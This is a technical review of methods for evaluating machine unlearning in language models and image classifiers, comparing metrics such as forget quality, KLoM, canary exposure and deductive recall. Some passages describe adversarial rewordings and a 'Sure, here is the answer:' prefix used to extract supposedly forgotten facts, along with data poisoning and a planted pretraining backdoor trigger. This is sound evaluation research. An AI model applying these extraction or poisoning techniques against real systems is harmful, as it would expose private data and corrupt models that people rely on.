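NPO's score at the 10 percent split is excellent, middling or failing, depending on who ran the test. The studies used different models and tuned NPO differently. Block and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best forget quality on two random seeds. The p-values also exaggerate the disagreement, since 0.942 and 0.029 correspond to gaps of about 0.04 and 0.10. The difference in model utility after NPO, which was 0.49 in the tests by Gupta and colleagues and 0.23 in those by Lizzo and Heck, is harder to explain.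 A mean of five p-values is also hard to interpret, because one trial near 0.9 and four near zero would average about 0.18.

In tests by Block and colleagues, their own method, which leaves the model frozen and adjusts its predictions with a small classifier, had the best average. It scored 0.914 at the 5 percent split and 0.671 at 10 percent. Forget quality needs a second score because a ruined model can pass. At the 5 percent split, RMU passed comfortably with 0.532, but the model's utility was 0.000. A ruined model can also fail, as when Lizzo and Heck measured a utility of zero and a forget quality of 1.4 × 10⁻²² after gradient ascent. A low forget quality therefore shows only that the model's truth ratios differ from those of a model that never learned the facts, not that it remembers any of them.

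Small differences between high scores mean very little. At the 1 percent split, Gupta and colleagues report 0.999 for SimNPO, 0.919 for NPO and 0.765 for RMU. With 40 questions, D can only be a multiple of 1/40. The exact test gives these scores when D is 3/40, 5/40 and 6/40, so the best and worst of the three methods are three questions apart.

### One retrained model is not enough

The natural standard for an unlearned model is the gap between two retrained models, since unlearning cannot be expected to match a retrained model more closely than another retrained model does. One comparison by Maini and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of this gap. Two of their retrained models, tested on 40 questions about two authors that neither had seen, had a p-value of 0.766, which corresponds to a gap of 0.15. RMU got the same score at the 1 percent split. The two retrained models also differed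 in how many authors they had learned, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of chance. Isolating it requires retraining many times on the same data.

With many retrained models, the experimenter could also check each question separately. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test pools the truth ratios and ignores which question produced each one. If an unlearned model still favored the truth about one author and gave unnaturally low probabilities to the truth about another, the two errors could cancel out.

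KLoM, short for "KL divergence of margins", compares unlearned image classifiers with classifiers trained without the forget set. *Attribute-to-Delete* introduced the measure, and Rinberg, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Unlearn-Bench*, turned it into a ready-made test. The margin is the model's log-odds for the correct label of an image. It is 0 when the model gives the label a probability of 0.5, and about 2.2 at a probability of 0.9. The experimenter trains 100 models without the forget set, applies the unlearning method to 100 models trained on everything, and records each model's margin on the same image. The experimenter then sorts each group's margins into a 20-bin histogram. KLoM is the KL divergence between the two histograms, which is zero if they are identical and can reach about 12. The experimenter then averages the results over forgotten, retained and unseen images.

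Suppose the retrained models give a photograph margins anywhere from −1 to 3, while the unlearned models all give it a margin close to 2. An experimenter who compared one model of each kind would see nothing unusual, because 2 is an ordinary margin for a retrained model, but histograms of the two groups' margins would be very different.

Rinberg and colleagues also argue that KLoM is harder to cheat than U-LiRA, which tests whether an attacker can tell forgotten images from unseen ones by the model's output. A useless classifier that gives every image the same output passes U-LiRA perfectly. KLoM penalizes that classifier because retrained models give different outputs for different images.

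Training so many models takes a lot of computation. Rinberg and colleagues spare others some of this work by publishing more than 100 retrained models for each of ten forget sets from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and for each of three from Living-17, a set of animal pictures. For language models, they only propose a method, which is to feed in the true text and compute the margin for the correct next token at every position. Training a hundred models may be feasible on a testbed like TOFU. In their paper on *OpenUnlearning*, a shared code library for unlearning tests, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) report a 15-minute turnaround for experiments with their billion-parameter TOFU model. If one retraining takes about that long, a hundred would take roughly a day on one graphics processor.

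The original model also varies with its training seed. Researchers often train one model, apply an unlearning method to it several times with different random seeds, and report the spread. In *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) compared this practice with a better one by running each method 11 times on one trained image classifier, then once on each of 11 classifiers that differed only in their training seed.

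Two of the methods involve no randomness, so all 11 runs from one classifier gave identical results. An experimenter who saw this might think that the methods were very reliable. But when the starting classifier changed, the accuracy of these two methods varied more than that of any other. The total variance is the sum of two parts:

total variance = variance between training seeds + average variance within a training seed

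The usual practice of repeating runs from one trained model measures only the second part, and only for that model. For a method without randomness, the second part is zero, so this practice misses all of the variation. The measured spread can also be too large if that model happens to be an unusually unstable starting point.

Lanyon and colleagues removed whole classes of images from small networks, so the effect may be larger or smaller for facts in a language model. The problem is relevant to TOFU because researchers often download the same published original and retrained models. This makes their results easier to compare, but chance features of those two models affect everyone's results in the same way, and repeating the experiment with the same models won't reveal this.

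### Testing the metrics themselves

With a synthetic testbed, researchers can also check whether a metric detects knowledge, because they can build models that certainly have the facts and others that certainly do not. Dorna and colleagues did this for 12 metrics, using TOFU's 10 percent forget set.

They trained 30 models with the forget-set facts and 30 without, varying the form of the data so that a metric could not do well just by responding to a familiar style. The models with the facts learned them from the original questions and answers, reworded answers or biographies. The models without the facts were trained on the retain set alone, or on the retain set plus either the forget-set questions with wrong answers or biographies of celebrities. They trained on each form of data at five learning rates and for two lengths of time, which gave 30 models of each kind. The first score in the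 table is the probability that a model with the facts scores higher than a model without them, where 0.5 is chance.

They then tested about 400 models that had gone through unlearning. For each metric, they kept only the models that had forgotten the facts according to that metric and were still usable. They compressed some of the models to 4-bit precision, which should not bring back any knowledge. In a separate test, they trained the unlearned models and a retrained model for one pass on the forget set. If the facts are gone, the unlearned model should not improve faster than the retrained one, and a score of 1 means it did not.

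| Metric | Separates models with and without the facts | Robust to compression | Robust to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Membership inference (based on loss) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Word overlap on paraphrased data | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

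Extraction strength, which had the best overall result, measures how little of the true answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest. Membership inference uses a model's output to estimate whether a text was in its training data.

The truth ratio was the best metric for telling which models had learned the facts, which supports Maini and colleagues' choice. (Dorna and colleagues rearranged the formula so that a higher value means more knowledge.) Its low score for relearning means, roughly, that the unlearned models gained more than twice as much from one pass as the retrained model did. So models had often passed the truth ratio test while still holding something useful for relearning the facts.

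Forget quality was not among the 12 metrics, so these results don't directly show whether it is reliable. The closest evidence comes from *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), which ran a similar test of 13 metrics on models that handle both images and text. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was the best at separating models that had the target knowledge from those that didn't, but it did less well after compression and relearning. The truth ratio showed the same pattern.

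Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods, and their results show how a ranking can mislead if it doesn't include a comparison with a retrained model. They measured forgetting on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less knowledge of the forget set. The retrained model, which never saw the facts, scored 0.31. SimNPO scored 0.32, but gradient difference scored 0.97, far more forgetting than the retrained model showed. Gradient difference still ranked first when they combined only forgetting and utility. It fell to last, and SimNPO ranked first, when they added a privacy score, which measures how closely a model resembles the retrained one in membership inference tests.

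### The same fact behind a different question

All these scores use a fixed list of questions, so a method can do well by suppressing only the familiar wordings.

Gupta and colleagues tested this with the 40 questions about the two authors in TOFU's smallest forget set. They used a second language model to rewrite each question in eight ways, for example as role play, an appeal to academic authority, a hypothetical or a sentence to complete. If an attempt failed, that model revised it and tried again. A third model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed, and they counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

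| Method | Forget quality | Leaks, average of eight kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

AltPO trains the model to give plausible alternative answers. The leak rates suggest that unlearning prevented only a small share of the leaks, but a model that never saw the two authors might also have a high leak rate. The threshold of 0.2 is low, and the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with word overlap. Llama 2 had a word overlap of 0.36 with TOFU's answers before it had learned anything about the authors. When a person checked ten of the responses, the judge was wrong about three, and in two of those it had counted a plausible but false answer as a leak.

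The main example in the paper has the same weakness. SimNPO's model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but "Al-Kuwaiti" means "the Kuwaiti", so a model never trained on facts about him could easily guess it. The attacks may well have recovered real knowledge in other cases. To measure how much, the experimenter would need to ask a retrained model the same questions and subtract its leak rate from the unlearned model's.

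Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages without any adversarial wording. Of 1,116 responses, 33 (2.95 percent) shared enough words with the reference answer to count as leaks. The rate was 10 percent in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Word overlap is a doubtful measure here, because a correct answer in a different script may share no words with the reference answer.

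Lizzo and Heck used forget quality to study unlearning across languages. They tested a method called UNLEARN, which looks for the part of the weights specific to the forget set and subtracts it. They applied it in one language and measured forget quality in another, using translations of TOFU that bilingual reviewers had checked. The table gives their results for Llama 3 at the 10 percent split. The figure in brackets is the gap D, calculated from the p-value for 400 questions.

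| Language of unlearning | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ (0.29) | 4 × 10⁻¹³ (0.27) | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ (0.31) | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ (0.31) | 8 × 10⁻¹² (0.26) |
| English | 0.257 (0.07) | 0.197 (0.08) | 0.249 (0.07) | 0.040 (0.10) | 0.174 (0.08) |
| Italian | 0.216 (0.07) | 0.195 (0.08) | 0.284 (0.07) | 0.0002 (0.15) | 0.014 (0.11) |
| Hindi | 0.002 (0.13) | 0.00004 (0.16) | 0.0000009 (0.19) | 0.154 (0.08) | 0.090 (0.09) |

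Lizzo and Heck count a score above 0.1 as success. By that standard, unlearning in English also works in Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi but fails in Hindi script, and unlearning in Hindi works only in Hindi script. They conclude that passing in one language does not guarantee that the information is inaccessible in another.

Judged by the gaps, unlearning in English looks like less of a failure. It reduced the gap in Hindi from 0.31 to 0.10, most of the way to the 0.07 that passes in English. Unlearning in Hindi failed more clearly, leaving a gap of 0.19 in Italian. Some of the verdicts also depend on the threshold. At 0.05, the level that Maini and colleagues used, unlearning in Hindi would also have worked in romanized Hindi. Damaged models can fail the test too, so a low score in a second language could mean either that the facts remain or that the model now handles the language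 badly. After unlearning in English, the model's utility in Hindi had fallen from 0.41 to 0.28.

Most tests ask about the forget set and the retain set in separate questions, so a method can succeed by learning to tell the two kinds of question apart and refusing or scrambling its answers to one kind. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, paired TOFU's questions so that each prompt asks about one author the model should have forgotten and one it should remember. A model that has really forgotten one author should still answer the question about the other. They found that many methods with good scores on the usual tests struggled with these prompts.

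*BLUR* (2025) reports results for such pairs on TOFU. After gradient ascent with KL minimization, word overlap for the retained authors was 0.586 when the question concerned them alone and 0.384 when the prompt also asked about a forgotten author. Some of that drop may come from the difficulty of answering two questions at once. Testing a retrained model on the same pairs would show how much. Models that had unlearned TOFU's authors were fairly robust to another kind of mixed prompt, general multiple-choice questions with forget-set information inserted.

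### The case for a fixed list

A fixed list of questions takes fewer resources to run than an adversarial test, because it needs no attacking model or judge and a computer can calculate every score directly from the model's probabilities. Gupta and colleagues limited their adversarial test to two authors because of the resources it required. A fixed list is also the same for everyone, while the results of an adversarial test depend on the attacker, the number of attempts and the judge, so a leak rate of 75 percent in one laboratory may not be comparable to the same figure in another. The scores for NPO vary widely even with TOFU's fixed questions, and they would probably vary more without them.

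Lizzo and Heck argue that passing a fixed test shows only success on that test. They are answering the defence that such a test is a practical and sufficient standard when broader testing would take too many resources. Their argument seems right for privacy, because someone trying to find out a secret will not keep to the test questions. It matters less when a researcher wants to discard bad methods quickly. If a usable model clearly favors the right answers to the test questions more than a retrained model does, it has not forgotten the facts, and no further attack is needed to show that.

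A compromise between a fixed list and an open-ended attack is to write the rewordings in advance and give everyone the same ones. Dorna and colleagues found that word overlap separated models with and without the facts better on paraphrased data (a score of 0.89) than on the original data (0.79). Beginning the model's answer with "Sure, here is the answer:" raised the score from 0.79 to 0.83. These tests included 30 models that had never learned the facts, so the improvement cannot come from questions that are easier to guess.

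## Planting errors and checking that their effect disappears

Researchers can also check unlearning by deliberately altering some of the training examples. They train a model on the data, check that the altered examples affected the model, apply an unlearning method to those examples, and measure how much of the effect remains.

The idea goes back to canaries, random strings that an experimenter inserts into training text to see whether a model memorizes them. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, ranked all possible strings by how probable the model found them, and defined a measure called exposure:

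exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the inserted string)

If the string is a six-digit number, there are a million possibilities, so exposure can range from 0 to about 20. A model that never saw the number is equally likely to rank it anywhere, so the median exposure is 1. The experimenter knows this without training such a model because the number was drawn at random.

Exposure can also fall without unlearning. In one experiment in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), exposure dropped to about 2 after tens of thousands of further training steps on other data, only slightly above the level for strings the model had never seen. To test whether an unlearning method has any effect beyond that of further training, the experimenter needs to compare the unlearned model with a copy that simply continued training.

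*Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) used canaries to test NPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At the strongest setting, the canary still appeared in 60 percent of the answers and 83 percent of the reasoning traces, so checking only the answers would have overstated the forgetting.

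### Swapping labels between two classes

Goel and colleagues designed the interclass confusion test for image classifiers. The experimenter takes equal numbers of training images from two classes, such as cats and dogs, and swaps their labels. The original model trains on these images and the remaining, correctly labelled ones. The mislabelled images are the forget set.

The statistic, called targeted error, is the share of cat and dog images that the model classifies as the other animal. Other mistakes, such as classifying a cat as a frog, don't count. Targeted error on the mislabelled training images shows whether the model remembers particular wrong labels, while targeted error on new photographs shows whether it still tends to confuse the two animals in general. Even after complete forgetting, targeted error doesn't fall to zero, because a model trained only on correct labels also mistakes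 some cats for dogs. The experimenter has to train such a model to learn the expected value.

In their main test on CIFAR-10, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of 4,000 images, half of the cats and half of the dogs in the training data. With half the labels wrong, a model can't learn from them which animal is which, but a model retrained without the swapped images can. An unlearning method therefore has to teach the model to tell cats from dogs as well as remove the effect of the wrong labels. For this reason, Goel and colleagues expect methods that never use the retain set to do badly.

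The interclass confusion test was tried on a 110-layer network, with only the last few layers retrained on correct labels. When the task was to forget a whole class of images, retraining the last layer alone was enough to match the scores of a fully retrained model. But the interclass confusion test showed that much of the planted confusion survived in the earlier layers. The test could detect leftover memorization when 1 percent of the training data had swapped labels, and leftover confusion about new images when 5 percent did. Assigning random wrong labels to random images caused no measurable confusion about new images. Similar classes were the hardest to separate again.

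A developer may find only some of the mislabelled images. Retraining is then no longer the right standard, because the retain set still contains the errors that nobody found. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reuses the test for this case. In *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), the new method Reload corrected more predictions than its competitors even with only 10 percent of the corrupted images, though this doesn't show that it removed the confusion completely. *MUBox* (2025) gave each method all the corrupted images and still found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the corruption. One method, PGU, could no longer preserve the classifier's accuracy when the number of wrong labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

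### Adding noise and keeping a record of it

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that needs no retrained model. Data poisoning means altering training data to change a model's behaviour. The experimenter picks a small share of the training images at random and adds a different Gaussian noise vector, ξ, to each, with variance ε² in every coordinate. The noise barely affects the model's accuracy. The experimenter keeps the clean images and the noise vectors.

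After unlearning, the experimenter computes the gradient g of the model's loss at each clean image, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. The statistic for that image is:

I = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (ε · ‖g‖)

Here ⟨g, ξ⟩ is the dot product of g and ξ, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. If the model has completely forgotten the noise, g does not depend on ξ, so we can treat its direction as fixed. The component of Gaussian noise along any fixed direction has mean 0 and variance ε². Dividing by ε makes the variance 1, so I follows the standard normal distribution, whatever the model's design. The average over P images then has mean 0 and a standard error of 1/√P.

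If a model still carries a trace of the noise, I is negative on average. Training lowered the model's loss on the noised image, so the loss tends to fall in the direction of the noise.

Pawelczyk and colleagues give an example with 750 noised CIFAR-10 images, for which the standard error is 0.037. The unlearning method, noisy gradient descent, continues training on the retain set and adds a little noise to each step. The last column of the table gives the share of noised images that an auditor could identify from I alone while wrongly flagging 1 percent of images paired with fresh noise. These shares are calculated from the normal distribution.

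| Noise | Average of I | Standard errors from 0 | Images identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, never used in training | 0.013 | 0.4 | 1.0% |
| Planted, before unlearning | −0.346 | 9.5 | 2.4% |
| Planted, after unlearning | −0.234 | 6.4 | 1.8% |

The method removed about a third of the effect, and what remains is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence from any single image is very weak, but the test is sensitive because it averages over hundreds of images. If the gradient pointed exactly against the noise, the value of I would be about −55 for images of this size.

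For this test to work, the experimenter must draw the noise independently of everything else that affects the model, and needs the model's weights to compute the gradient, which must be nonzero. The gradient must be computed at the clean image, because at the noised image it would depend on ξ even in a model that had never seen the noise. An average far from zero proves that the model depends on the noise, but an average of zero does not prove independence, because positive and negative values can cancel. Many methods train on the forget set, so they could push I above zero for some images and leave it below zero for others. Looking at the whole distribution would catch some of these cases.

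*Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the same statistic but judges a method by how much the average changes. This gives up the test's main advantage, a known target of zero. A fall from 0.346 to 0.234 is still a clear failure when measured against that target.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Each method could use up to 10 percent of the original training computation. Because Gaussian noise cannot be added to words, they added it to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. None of the methods completely removed the noise's effect while matching a retrained model's accuracy, although most did well on a standard membership inference test.

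How well unlearning worked also depended on the type of poison. With 750 images altered to damage the classifier as much as possible, continued training on the retain set raised accuracy from 81.7 to 87.7 percent, close to the 89.2 percent that a retrained model reached. The same method did little or nothing to remove the effect of the Gaussian noise.

One newer method, PINT, does pass. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) introduced it in *Forget What Comes Next*. It trains a model so that its final internal activations on the forget set contain as little information as possible about the next token. They tested it on a 2.7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model whose pretraining data included the noise. PINT made the noise undetectable and kept 91 percent of the model's utility, while the best of six other methods kept 63 percent. Utility here compares perplexity, a measure of how badly a model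 predicts text, before and after unlearning. The figures mean that perplexity on clean text rose by about 10 percent with PINT and 59 percent with the best of the other methods.

This is a large improvement, but Pawelczyk helped devise both the test and the method. Shkabrii and colleagues also searched many settings for every method and used the noise test to compare them. Repeating the test on noised examples not used in the search would be a stricter check.

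Planting signals during pretraining is expensive, so Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, put many experiments into one training run. One experiment planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, in 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, and the trigger worked in the finished model.

### Replacing true facts with false ones

A model can also forget a planted error without returning to what it knew before. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) built a test that distinguishes the two outcomes. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people and changed many of them, for example by moving Nelson Mandela's birthplace to the United States. They then had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages, each with five false facts about one person, so that each false fact appeared about 60 times. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the passages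 and applied unlearning methods to remove the passages' effect.

The statistic is accuracy on the true facts. After complete forgetting, it should equal 65.84 percent, the clean model's accuracy before training on the false passages. Because those passages came last in training, the clean model serves as the retrained model, and no extra training is needed.

The experimenter has to check that the planted errors affected the model. Passages containing only false facts lowered accuracy by four points, to 61.46 percent, which left little to restore. When each passage also included five true facts about unrelated subjects, accuracy fell to 44.45 percent. Pawelczyk and colleagues had a similar problem with a different kind of poison, meant to make a classifier mislabel one chosen image. It failed in 71 percent of cases, and in those there was no effect to unlearn.

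The next table shows what happened after passages with four unrelated facts lowered accuracy to 45.72 percent. Its last three columns cover only the questions that the clean model answered correctly and the corrupted model got wrong. The KL method here pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the corrupted model.

| Method | Accuracy on all facts | True answer restored | New wrong answer | Wrong answer unchanged |
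|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 63.41% | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| KL | 41.95% | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 35.29% | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

Gradient ascent removed 88 percent of the wrong answers and NPO removed 94 percent, so they would have scored almost equally on a test that measured only forgetting. But gradient ascent mostly replaced one error with another. NPO restored most of the true answers without using any text that stated them, so the false passages had suppressed the original knowledge without erasing it. True answers came back more often for the kinds of facts that the clean model usually answered correctly, such as citizenship, than for causes of death or awards.

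Rezaei and colleagues corrupted the model with LoRA, which makes a restricted kind of change to the weights, and had the unlearning methods make the same kind of change. This favoured restoration, because a method could in principle undo the corruption exactly. When they corrupted the model differently, by putting the names of five famous people into Wikipedia passages about other people, accuracy on those five fell from 67.28 to 30.86 percent, and no method raised it above 32.41 percent.

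NPO's success also did not carry over to *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers. The paper introduced model state arithmetic (MSA), which takes a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set, trains that copy on the forget set, and subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the final model.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted | After NPO | After MSA |
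|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, first paper | 65.84% | 44.45% | 63.91% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, later paper | 64.80% | 44.31% | 48.45% | 63.95% |
| OLMo 2 7B, later paper | 49.76% | 37.60% | 34.73% | 47.80% |

NPO repaired about nine-tenths of the damage in the first paper and a fifth of the damage to the Llama model in the second, but it made the OLMo model worse. The papers used different models and software, so the cause of these differences is unclear, but NPO evidently does not restore facts reliably.

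MSA comes close to passing, but its best scores use the copy saved just before training on the false passages. In this test that copy is the clean model, so a developer could go back to it. In practice the model would have learned other things after that copy was saved, so the results with older copies are more informative. With a copy of OLMo 2 saved about 3.5 trillion training tokens earlier, MSA still reached 45.67 percent.

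### Are planted errors too unusual?

Planted errors may be harder to remove than most of the data that people want removed. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they checked on simple linear models. Poisoned examples moved the weights further than ordinary examples did, so a method with limited compute has more to undo. They also moved the weights almost at right angles to the direction in which clean data moves them, so more training on clean data hardly reverses the shift.

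Planted errors can also be easier to remove. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that RESTOR's false facts leave a very distinctive mark on the weights, which would explain why MSA could remove them with a very old copy of the model but did worse on TOFU's fictional authors. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) points to regularity, or how much the corrupted examples resemble one another. The Potion method removes highly regular poisons very well but fails badly on irregular data. Data that unrelated people ask to have deleted would presumably be irregular, so success on a regular poison is weak evidence that a method can handle such requests.

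Goel and colleagues answer the objection that their test is too hard by arguing that a model that still shows the planted confusion cannot be equivalent to one that was never trained on the swapped labels, so the method has failed, however odd the examples were. This argument is decisive against any method that is claimed to remove arbitrary data, but weaker against one with a narrower purpose, because leftover noise in a photograph does not show that the method would also leave traces of someone's address. Goel and colleagues also accept that passing their test does not guarantee complete unlearning.

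The argument also applies only when the remaining effect is the planted one. Gradient ascent scored badly on RESTOR partly because it damaged the model. After gradient ascent, the model lost 32 percent of the facts it had still answered correctly after the corruption, compared with 4 percent after NPO. This is also a failure when compared with a retrained model, since a model that never read the false passages would know those facts. Someone who only wants to remove a dangerous skill may not care about restoring earlier knowledge, and might even not want it restored.

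## Testing facts that can be deduced from other facts

A model can unlearn a fact but still know other facts from which it can be deduced. Suppose an unlearning method removes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still knows that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, a user can ask about both relationships and deduce the removed fact. Random Birthdays avoids this problem because its facts are independent, but real facts rarely are. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces EDU-RELAT, a testbed of invented facts that are deliberately linked. Camila Flores is one of the fictional people in it.

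### Deductive closure, recall and accuracy

Wu and colleagues write each fact as a triple of a person, a relationship and another person, and connect the triples with rules. One rule is that if Z is X's husband and Z is Y's father, then Y is X's child. The deductive closure of a set of facts is the set plus everything the rules can derive from it, in any number of steps. A method has deeply unlearned a fact if it is not in the deductive closure of the facts that remain in the model.

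A minimal set is a group of facts whose removal achieves this, with none to spare: if the model gets any of them back, the target can be deduced again. There may be several minimal sets. To remove Camila's child, a method has to remove the target fact and either the husband or the father. The two scores are:

recall = the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using the minimal set for which this share is largest

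accuracy = the share of all facts outside that minimal set that the model still knows

Suppose a model knows ten facts. Three are the target fact, the husband fact and the father fact. Another is that Xavier's child is Wyatt, which no rule uses for now, and the other six give birth years and jobs. Each minimal set has two facts, so the model should keep the other eight.

| Facts removed | Can the target be deduced? | Recall | Accuracy |
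|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Yes | 1/2 = 0.50 | 8/8 = 1.00 |
| Target, father | No | 2/2 = 1.00 | 8/8 = 1.00 |
| Target, father, husband | No | 2/2 = 1.00 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| Target, father, two birth years | No | 2/2 = 1.00 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Target, four birth years | Yes | 1/2 = 0.50 | 4/8 = 0.50 |

A recall below 1, even 0.9, always means that the target can still be deduced, because a method that blocked every derivation would have removed at least one complete minimal set.

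Finding the minimal set that gives the highest recall can take too much computation, so Wu and colleagues approximate it. For each way of deriving the target, their program removes one of the premises at random, then does the same for every way of deriving that premise. Finally, it puts back any fact that did not need to be removed. For more than half of the facts, repeated runs found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets. If the program misses the set with the highest recall, the reported recall is too low.

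### Forgetting one family relationship

EDU-RELAT describes 100 invented people in a four-generation family network. It contains 400 facts about family relationships, 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules about family relationships. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on all 700 facts and chose 55 target facts, five for each of the 11 kinds of relationship. They then removed one target at a time, using each unlearning method at several strengths.

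The four methods were gradient ascent, NPO, task vector, and a version of Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method. Task vector trains a copy of the model on the target until it overfits, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model. The table gives the average accuracy once recall reached at least 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Harry Potter method |
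|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5B) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Even with the best result, 0.77, the model lost about 160 other facts in order to forget one. When Wu and colleagues instead required an accuracy of at least 0.8, gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.75 on Llama 2 and 0.73 on Llama 3. NPO reached 0.70 on Llama 2, 0.44 on Llama 3, and only 0.18 on GPT2-XL. Removing the target alone was easy, and gradient ascent did it with little loss of accuracy.

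The methods trained only on the target fact, without access to the rules, so they could reach a high recall only if their side effects happened to hit the right facts. The damage was not random, though. For a target with a large minimal set (some have more than ten facts), a method that deleted facts at random would have to delete most of what the model knew to reach a recall of 0.8.

Wu and colleagues found that the damage was mainly to family relationships. After gradient ascent, accuracy on the biographical facts stayed above 0.8 in both Llama models but was only 0.6 on family relationships. They attribute this to the similarity between those facts and the target. The form of the questions may also contribute. In EDU-RELAT, the answer to a question such as "Who is Quentin Perry to Richard Perry?" is one of 11 words, in this case "child". A method that makes the model less likely to say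 "child" could make it answer many such questions incorrectly without removing the information it has stored about each family. This would both raise recall and lower accuracy.

The small number of possible answers also makes guessing easier, as do the names. Children usually have their father's surname, and first names match gender, so a model that had never seen the facts could guess that Xavier Ross is Wyatt Ross's father or brother. Wu and colleagues don't report how often such guesses succeed.

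### *Behemoth*: linked facts in an artificial language

The models in EDU-RELAT already knew what husbands and fathers were before they learned about the Ross family. In *Behemoth*, Eugenia Iofinova and Dan Alistarh removed that background by training a model from random weights on text with no human words. Each fact is a triple of numbers, such as (125, 2, 48), which means that relationship 2 has the value 48 for subject 125. Filler tokens between the numbers take the place of ordinary words. Every token has a single role, so a token used in a subject's name never appears in a value.

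The model has 31 million parameters, which is small enough to train in a day on one graphics processor. In the basic version there are 120,000 subjects with six relationships each, and a random choice among 400 values for every one. After 460 passes through the data, the model gave the right value 95 percent of the time. The amount of information in the values is:

120,000 × 6 × log₂ 400 ≈ 720,000 × 8.64 ≈ 6.2 million bits

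Iofinova and Alistarh count about 21 million bits because they include the bits needed to write down each fact's subject and relationship. The question supplies both, so the model has to recall only the value. By the lower count, which leaves out the subject and relationship, the model stores about 0.2 bits per parameter.

Two other versions contain linked facts. In the correlated version, the first two relationships have only two possible values and always agree, so knowing one means knowing the other. In the nested version, each value has one of 40 further properties, and the subject inherits that property. Iofinova and Alistarh compare this to learning that Mary works at Acme Corp, that Acme is in Springfield and that Mary lives in Springfield. The training text states all three kinds of fact.

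They chose the number of subjects so that the model could learn nearly all the facts but had little capacity left. This lets them estimate whether the model derives the linked facts or memorizes them separately, by calculating how many bits it would need in each case.

| Version | Subjects | Accuracy | Bits if memorized separately | Bits if derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 120,000 | 95% | 6.2 million | – |
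| Correlated | 170,000 | 98% | 6.2 million | 6.0 million |
| Nested | 80,000 | 97% | 6.7 million | 4.1 million |

If the model had derived Mary's town from her employer, it should have had room for far more than 80,000 subjects. The total is close to that of the other versions only if the model memorized the town as a separate fact. Even with five times as many passes, accuracy on 120,000 subjects reached only 85 percent for employers and 88 percent for towns.

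### Which changes spread, and what forgetting cost

Iofinova and Alistarh changed one fact, ten facts or a whole relationship. They used ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA and, for single facts, ROME, which replaces a fact by calculating a change to particular layers. The edits did not include the linked facts, so any change in those had to result from the edits to other facts.

| Version | What they changed | Success on the changed facts | Spread to the linked facts |
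|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | One fact, with ROME | 100% | 90% |
| Correlated | A whole relationship, with full fine-tuning | High | Almost none |
| Nested | One fact | Complete | Practically none |
| Nested | A whole relationship, with full fine-tuning | Nearly complete | None |

More surprisingly, full fine-tuning could change one of the two correlated relationships and leave the other in place, even though they had always agreed in training. Anyone could then infer the "forgotten" value from the other relationship. LoRA with a low rank, which restricts the weight change more tightly, spread the forgetting further. Depending on the choice of layers, unlearning erased most of the second relationship or preserved almost all of it.

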